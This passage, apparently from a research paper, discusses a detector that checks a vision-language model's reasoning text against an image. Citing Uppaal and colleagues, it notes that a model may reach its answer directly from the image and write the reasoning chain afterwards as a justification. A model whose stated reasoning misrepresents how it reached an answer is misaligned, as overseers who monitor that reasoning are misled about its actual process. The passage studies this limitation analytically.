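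A detector that compares a sentence with a picture can check whether the sentence is true of the picture, but not whether the model used the sentence to reach its answer. Uppaal and colleagues acknowledge that a model can go straight from its internal representation of the image to an answer and write the chain as a justification. For example, if a model misreads a side length in a diagram of a triangle, correcting the text makes it match the diagram, but the model may already have taken its answer from the image.
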